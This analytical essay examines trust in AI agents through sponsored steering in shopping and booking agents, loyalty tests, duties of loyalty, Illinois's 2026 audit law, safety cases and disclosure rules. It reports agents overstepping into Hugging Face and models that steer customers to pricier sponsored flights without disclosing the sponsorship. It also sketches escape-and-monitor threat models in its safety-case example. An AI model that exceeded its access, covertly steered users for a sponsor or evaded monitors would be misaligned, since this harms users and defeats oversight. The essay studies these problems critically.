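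That is only modestly reassuring, because OpenAI took 11 days to trace its agents' activity even inside its own systems, and AISI is still checking its past tests for cases it may have missed. Some of the conditions that contributed to these incidents could also arise in ordinary work. For example, a business might leave an agent running overnight on a task that turns out to be impossible, with access to services that other agents use. The protections in public products should make overstepping much rarer in such work, but the best figure for how much rarer comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments on a single test.

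## Agents that shop and book while their developer has other interests

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something their developer didn't want, but an agent can also harm its user by doing what its developer wants. Manzini and colleagues describe an assistant that favours hotels and airlines that pay, although its user takes it for a trusted friend. Her bookings all go through, with the right dates. She is unlikely to notice that she paid too much, because she delegated the search to avoid comparing hotels herself.

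Some illustrative figures show how large this cost can be. Suppose 1% of bookings fail, at a cost of $400 each, and the agent steers 40% of bookings to an option that costs $15 more than an equally good one. Then

average loss per booking = 0.01 × $400 + 0.40 × $15 = $4 + $6.

The steering costs users more than the failures do, but every steered booking would pass a test of task completion. The developer also has less reason to fix the steering. Halving the failure rate would save users $2 a booking and please the developer too, whereas halving the steering would save users $3 a booking but cost the developer commission.

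Ordinary tests of ability may also fail to detect advertising. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers prompted language models to work advertisements into their replies, and scores on some benchmarks fell by only about 2%.

### Buying through an assistant

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from merchants such as Etsy without leaving ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* reports that the company had been counting on sales commissions, but few merchants joined and users tended to buy elsewhere. Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout. Albu (2026), in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*, reports that shoppers completed purchases there at about a third of the rate on Walmart's own site. A Walmart executive quoted in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's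 Instant Checkout* thought shoppers were afraid of receiving five separate boxes, so the lower rate doesn't show that they doubted OpenAI's loyalty.

In March 2026, OpenAI handed purchases over to partners' apps inside ChatGPT, including Expedia's and Booking.com's, and gave up some or all of the commission. Agents have since gained other ways to buy. In September, Shopify began letting agents that use a web browser check out at all its eligible merchants, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026).

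Some of the agents a user meets in this way belong to the seller. Walmart decided to put its assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) describes "Business Agents" that answer customers' questions for eligible American companies. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, summarises a paper that compares such agents to rented bowling shoes because they are easy to use and suit the place that provides them, but the customer doesn't own them, and their owner has an incentive to design them in the seller's favour. The alternative is for the customer to bring her own agent.

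Advertising has grown faster than checkout. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. By October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), it was reporting ads in 89 countries and annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion as of 31 August. Users can avoid the ads by paying for a higher plan or, under the terms OpenAI announced in February, by accepting fewer free messages a day.

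### What the companies promise

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it labels them and shows them separately. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you". According to Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans*, Anthropic said at the time that it would keep Claude free of ads and that advertisers would not influence Claude's responses. The same article reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said Google had no plans for ads in Gemini. That is a weaker commitment than a promise not to run them.

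In October, OpenAI described how its advertising works (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). One language model reads the conversation and nominates possible ads, an auction helps decide which of them appear, and a separate system writes the answer. If the description is accurate, this separation removes the most direct way for an advertiser to affect an answer, but it doesn't rule out an indirect one. OpenAI's sycophantic update of 2025 showed that a new training signal can change a model's behaviour unintentionally, and a signal that happened to reflect advertising income could do the same. OpenAI's promise about answers also doesn't cover how a travel company ranks hotels in its own app.

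Altman's pledge is precise enough to test, but independent tests are hard to find. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa's *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026) examines who sees the ads. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) concerns how well the ads match the conversation. A proper test would compare answers with and without a paying advertiser.

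### Biases nobody chose

An agent may favour some sellers even if nobody pays its developer. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to measure this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* The agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to choose one for a typical buyer. In each of eight categories, such as staplers and washing machines, the researchers shuffled the products hundreds of times and randomly varied their prices, ratings and labels. This randomness let them estimate how each change affected the agent's choice.

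All three models tested preferred the top row, but their column preferences differed. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it moved from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Labels also affected the agents' choices. The estimates below are for a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

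| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The "sponsored" label slightly reduced the odds that the agents would choose a product. But sellers buy sponsored listings to get a better position, and position mattered much more than the label. The study estimates that moving a product from the bottom row to the top and adding the label would still roughly triple its odds of being chosen by Claude Sonnet 4.

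Sellers can exploit these biases without paying anyone. When another AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agents, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, and by more than 20 in two cases, though three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect. Chu and Hou (2026) found in *Incumbent Advantage* that three models always recommended well-known skincare brands when the products had identical specifications. A rival could overcome this preference with a slightly higher rating or invented claims of clinical evidence.

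These experiments used simplified shops and models that newer ones have since replaced. The exact preferences probably won't last, because an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preferred row from the bottom to the top. The more lasting problem is that businesses can sell the advantage created by a bias nobody intended. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller with the "Overall Pick" label could charge 92% more without losing sales. A booking site could sell that label to hotels, and the agent's developer could truthfully say that it took no money from the hotels. Advertisers can also reach an agent through the software tools it uses, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures tool servers that deliver ads to agents.

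### Models told to favour sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, came closer to the paying-hotel example by giving the agent a conflict of interest. They told each of 23 models that it was assisting customers of a flight-booking company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour those airlines. In the main test, the model could recommend a sponsored flight or an equivalent one at little more than half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and reasoning setting, and chose sponsors at random so that a model's bias towards particular airlines wouldn't affect the result.

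All but five of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and the last column below shows how often each model then failed to mention the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Didn't mention the sponsorship |
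|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | about 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus did best of these models on the first measure and worst on the second, so a single loyalty score could be misleading. None of the models lied about prices or flight times, but some praised the sponsored flight much more than the one the customer wanted. This could matter because AI models can be persuasive. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) notes that a review of 121 randomised trials found them as good as people at shifting perceptions.

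Customers who seemed well off got the expensive recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for those who seemed poorer. Wu and colleagues also varied the commission from 1% to 20%. Models responded more consistently to the customer's apparent wealth than to the size of the commission, which suggests that they were mostly following the general aim of the instruction rather than calculating the company's profit.

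These results show what may happen when a company adds a sponsorship arrangement to a model that another company trained. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the results don't show that ChatGPT or any other product steers its users. Even a well-meaning company might not be able to prevent steering. When the instructions said to consider only the customer's interests, most models improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

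Users may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a short request for a table in the user's message removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. The request didn't solve the problem of harmful products, such as predatory loans. This defence also requires users to suspect a conflict of interest and read the table, which removes much of the benefit of delegating.

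### Testing for loyalty

A defender of reliability assurance can reply that loyalty is a kind of behaviour, so developers can specify and test it like any other. This seems largely right. One simple specification is that an agent's choice shouldn't change when a hotel starts paying the developer. The tester then only has to compare the agent's choices on the same requests with and without the payment, and doesn't need to decide which hotel is best for the user.

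The comparison is necessary because agents also make expensive choices for reasons unrelated to their developer's interests. In the mock shop, where nobody was paying to influence its choices, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small.

The number of trials needed to detect steering depends on how subtle it is. Suppose an agent picks a certain hotel for 50% of requests without payment and 70% with it. A tester needs about 93 bookings under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If payment raises the share only to 52%, she needs about 9,800 under each. If every diverted user pays $15 more, this smaller effect costs users an average of 30 cents a booking, or $3 million over ten million bookings.

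The tester also needs access to the whole product. If the agent searches only a list of hotels that have paid to be on it, adding a line about sponsorship to the model's instructions will not show how those payments affect its choices. She would have to switch the payment on and off at the point where it affects the list, and only the company can let her do that. The test should include rich and poor customers, and check what the agent discloses as well as what it picks. Wu and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own test before a company uses it with ads. Allouah and colleagues call for continuous auditing because updates can change agents' choices.

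An agent that passes may still serve its user badly, because it may prefer the top row whether or not the developer is paid. Detecting this requires knowing how well off the user ends up. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, offers one way to measure that. In it, AI agents for customers and businesses search, negotiate and trade with each other using made-up data. Researchers can therefore specify what each customer wants, which is harder with real customers, and measure how much she gains.

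The remaining weakness of loyalty tests is that the developer may profit from the behavior they are meant to detect. A company has little reason to avoid finding wrong dates, but it may prefer not to look for profitable steering, or may remove the steering only during tests. It therefore matters more who runs a loyalty test than who runs an accuracy test.

### A legal duty of loyalty

Lawyers and many financial advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty, partly because clients can't judge the work themselves. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2016 that online companies holding people's data, which he called "information fiduciaries", should owe those people similar duties. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a duty of loyalty in privacy law that would stop companies from designing products that work against the interests of the people who trust them. These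 proposals were mainly about personal data, but the argument seems at least as strong for an agent that spends someone's money.

Existing law offers two models. In the US, investment advisers can keep many conflicts of interest if they disclose them fully and the client consents. The UK went further at the end of 2012 and stopped financial advisers from taking commission on the retail investments they recommended. The law also often makes a human agent who takes a secret commission hand it over, even if the client lost nothing. With a similar rule for AI agents, users would not have to prove that they could have found a cheaper hotel.

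Disclosure is the milder option but may work poorly for agents. A user who is asleep while her agent books a hotel won't read a notice about commission. Companies also have a reason to make such notices easy to miss. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which an advertising disclosure reduced people's trust in an AI system because the system seemed less neutral. On the warranted-trust account, this loss of trust might be what the disclosure should achieve.

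A ban on commissions would remove the conflict, but someone would still have to pay for the service. OpenAI says that ads keep ChatGPT free for more people, and The Decoder reports that only about 5% of its users pay. If loyal agents were available only by subscription, poorer users would be left with agents that sellers fund.

In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen made a more basic objection to Balkin's proposal. A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and if the company earns its money from advertising, those duties would conflict with a duty to its users. They also feared that a vague duty would make such companies look respectable and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limits on their market power. These objections count more against a general duty to act in users' interests than against a narrow ban on secret commissions, which a company can obey while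 still aiming for profit.

A duty of loyalty would also not cover unintended biases. If an agent tends to pick options from the top row, its developer has been careless at worst, and the law handles carelessness under a separate duty of care.

A ban on secret commissions would let a user have what Graham calls confidence in her booking agent. But the ban would protect her only if somebody enforced it. A booking steered by a commission looks like any other to the user, so enforcement would require someone with the power to inspect the developer's contracts and payments.

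## Independent audits and the Illinois law of 2026

A user can't check a developer's commissions or its published success rates herself, so under both accounts of trust she depends on someone who can inspect the developer's business. Outside governance is one of the three levels of evidence in Google DeepMind's account, but many of the outsiders who have examined developers so far were invited by the developer and worked on its terms.

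Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits of the largest AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York, whose laws were the main models for the Act, don't require these audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as part of a wider shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

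### Who has to undergo an audit

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The details are in the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. This is the text that the state Senate passed, so the signed Act could differ in places.

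The audit applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic are well above the revenue threshold. The law would normally not cover a travel company that builds a booking agent on one of their models, because the travel company didn't train the model.

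Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how it will deal with catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

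The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer decides what to write under each, sets its own thresholds for when a model becomes dangerous, and chooses its own precautions.

### What the auditor examines

Once a year, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these requirements, including its own framework. The auditor must explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer that wrote a lax framework and followed it could pass.

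The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer may hire a different firm the following year, so an auditor that wants repeat business still has some reason to be lenient. Auditors must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and they may see whatever they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer can require them to read the material on its premises and forbid them to copy it.

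The X Radio, a local news outlet, reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the audit's content and the protection of proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

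A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic, so bad publicity would probably deter these companies more than the penalty would.

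The bill also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations to the state, and requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. Such reports could reveal facts that an annual audit misses, since some of OpenAI's staff knew about its agents' message board well before the July break-in.

### What an audit could tell a user

The audit bears on the four DeepMind conditions very unevenly.

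| Condition | What an audit could show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is capable | Whether the developer tested for dangerous abilities | How often the assistant does ordinary tasks correctly |
| The assistant is aligned | Whether the developer assessed the risk that a model escapes control | Whether the assistant steers users towards sponsors |
| The developer is competent | Whether its security, internal controls and incident response work as described | Its skill at building a good product |
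| The developer has suitable motives and commitments | Whether it kept its published safety commitments | Its commissions and other conflicts of interest with users |

An audit could provide the most evidence about the developer's competence at controlling severe risks. It could also provide some evidence about the developer's commitments, because a company that keeps promises it would gain by breaking, even when no outsider would notice, shows something about its character. But a company might guard carefully against disasters and still take secret commissions from hotels.

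The audit hardly covers ordinary product reliability. If a fault made an AI travel agent botch bookings at a cost of $400 each, it would take 2.5 million botched bookings to cause $1 billion in losses. Even then, a mistake about dates isn't a weapon, a crime or an escape from control. The audit of capability also concerns models that can do too much, which is the opposite of what worries most users.

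The published reports may still have some indirect influence. A travel company choosing between two models might prefer the developer whose report found fewer problems. DLA Piper (2026) says it is not yet clear whether the reports will affect the vendors and customers that offer tools built on these models.

The rules on reporting incidents are similarly narrow. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and there is no sign that it caused $1 billion in damage. It would therefore have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, the deception had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it had happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether the break-in met each of these conditions.

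### Promises that developers can change

Where such laws don't apply, users depend on policies that developers write for themselves. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three companies had set conditions for halting development, and that they might update their policies as they learned more.

Anthropic made a large change of this kind in February 2026. It had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the rewritten policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. It promised to publish safety roadmaps and issue regular risk reports. The argument is reasonable, but it excuses a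 company from pausing whenever competition is close, which is when the company is most tempted to neglect safety.

OpenAI had allowed itself similar flexibility in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not rise.

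The Illinois bill would not forbid either change. A developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Until it does so, it can be fined for breaking the old one. The law covers only what a developer includes in its framework. OpenAI (2026) keeps a separate document for legal requirements in California and the European Union, and says its main safety policy includes practices that go beyond them. It can drop those extra practices more easily.

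In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could notice a problem while a model is still in training, whereas an annual auditor might read about it months later. But these promises are voluntary, and their value depends on details such as whether the evaluators can publish without the company's permission.

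Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It sounds similar to the Illinois law, but nobody can enforce it in court.

### Safety cases

An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its procedures may never ask whether those procedures make the system safe. A safety case addresses that question. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

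In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases, a goal OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to be as rigorous about AI models as about aviation or nuclear power.

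Suppose a developer claims that an agent in training won't harm anyone outside the company. This claim is hard to dispute as a whole, so a safety case divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, as in this invented example.

| Claim | Evidence | A reviewer's possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach the internet | Other models tried to escape and failed | Those models were weaker than this one |
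| If it gets out, staff receive an alert within 15 minutes | The monitor caught planted escapes | The new model may write down less of its reasoning |
| Staff will stop it in time | They did so in a drill | The drill took place during office hours |

The reviewer can also question how the claims fit together. If the company says only that it has several layers of protection, the reviewer can't tell whether they could fail together, for example because an agent that can escape can also disable the monitor.

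OpenAI's guidelines would produce some of the evidence that such an argument needs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend attacking the test environment with versions of the model taken from the training run, which would answer the first objection in the table. They also recommend storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can later check what happened. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the release of the finished model, so they would not produce a safety case for a booking agent.

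They also leave most of the disputing to insiders. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case, any of whom could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. It also said that an internal advisory group might review the company's decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board might oversee them. Outsiders can't dispute a safety case they haven't seen, but if OpenAI wrote the practice into its Illinois framework, the auditor would at least have to check that the company followed it.

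Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as good evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that standards could provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. He thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully carried them out, but he isn't sure they would be enough.

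More recently, OpenAI suggested that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. Those levels would depend partly on how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI calculates its own scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and its chief scientist accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

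### Rules about how human a system seems

Other laws regulate the impression a system makes on users. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft would have required providers to tell users that they were dealing with an AI and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. It would also have banned services designed to make users dependent or to replace their social lives.

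California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires a clear notice if a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human. Operators must also give users they know are minors a reminder at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue, which the Illinois bill doesn't allow. But the law excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, so it would probably not apply to an airline's booking assistant.

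The EU's AI Act has a broader disclosure duty. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. All three sets of rules address part of the concern about human-like design in the DeepMind paper, but notices don't stop people from bonding with systems they know are machines. China's proposed limits on design go further because they don't depend on the user noticing anything.

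Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer to addressing over-trust. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them and stay aware of "automation bias". The EU has postponed this duty until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Awareness alone may not achieve much. Anthropic's testers missed more planted commands later in a session, and the effect of a warning about automation bias might fade in the same way.

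### Whether audits improve trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubted that more auditing helps people place their trust well. In her Reith Lectures of 2002, published as *A Question of Trust*, she argued that Britain had greatly increased its demands for audits, targets and disclosure without reducing suspicion of professionals and public bodies. People need information they can assess, and publishing more information may not help them tell honest claims from false ones. Targets can also lead professionals to serve their auditors instead of the public.

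Her argument applies rather well to the Illinois law. The typical user of a booking agent will not read, and could not judge, a redacted report on whether a company substantially complied with a technical document.

One could reply that she doesn't have to, just as patients take medicines without reading the clinical trials because they have reason to trust the regulators who did. Manzini and colleagues similarly describe auditors and regulators as "custodians of public trust". O'Neill recognised that people rely on others' guarantees, but thought a chain of guarantees was useful only if it ended with someone they had good reason to trust.

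Whether the user has such a reason depends on how often auditors find what is wrong. Suppose 80% of developers comply, auditors never fault a developer that does, and they catch a share d of those that don't. Then

P(developer complies, given a clean report) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2(1 − d)).

If auditors catch 70% of violators, a clean report raises the probability of compliance from 80% to 93%. If they catch only 20%, the probability rises to just 83%, and the user learns very little from the report. The published reports would look the same in both cases.

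The reply is therefore sound for auditors with a known record, but nobody yet knows d for audits of frontier AI developers. The Illinois bill requires each report to describe its methods and disclose conflicts of interest, which will help experts judge the auditors. A more direct test, which the bill doesn't require, would be for two firms to audit the same developer separately. If the second firm found eight serious deviations and the first had found four of those eight, the first firm's catch rate would be roughly half, assuming that a deviation found by one firm was no more likely to be found by the other.
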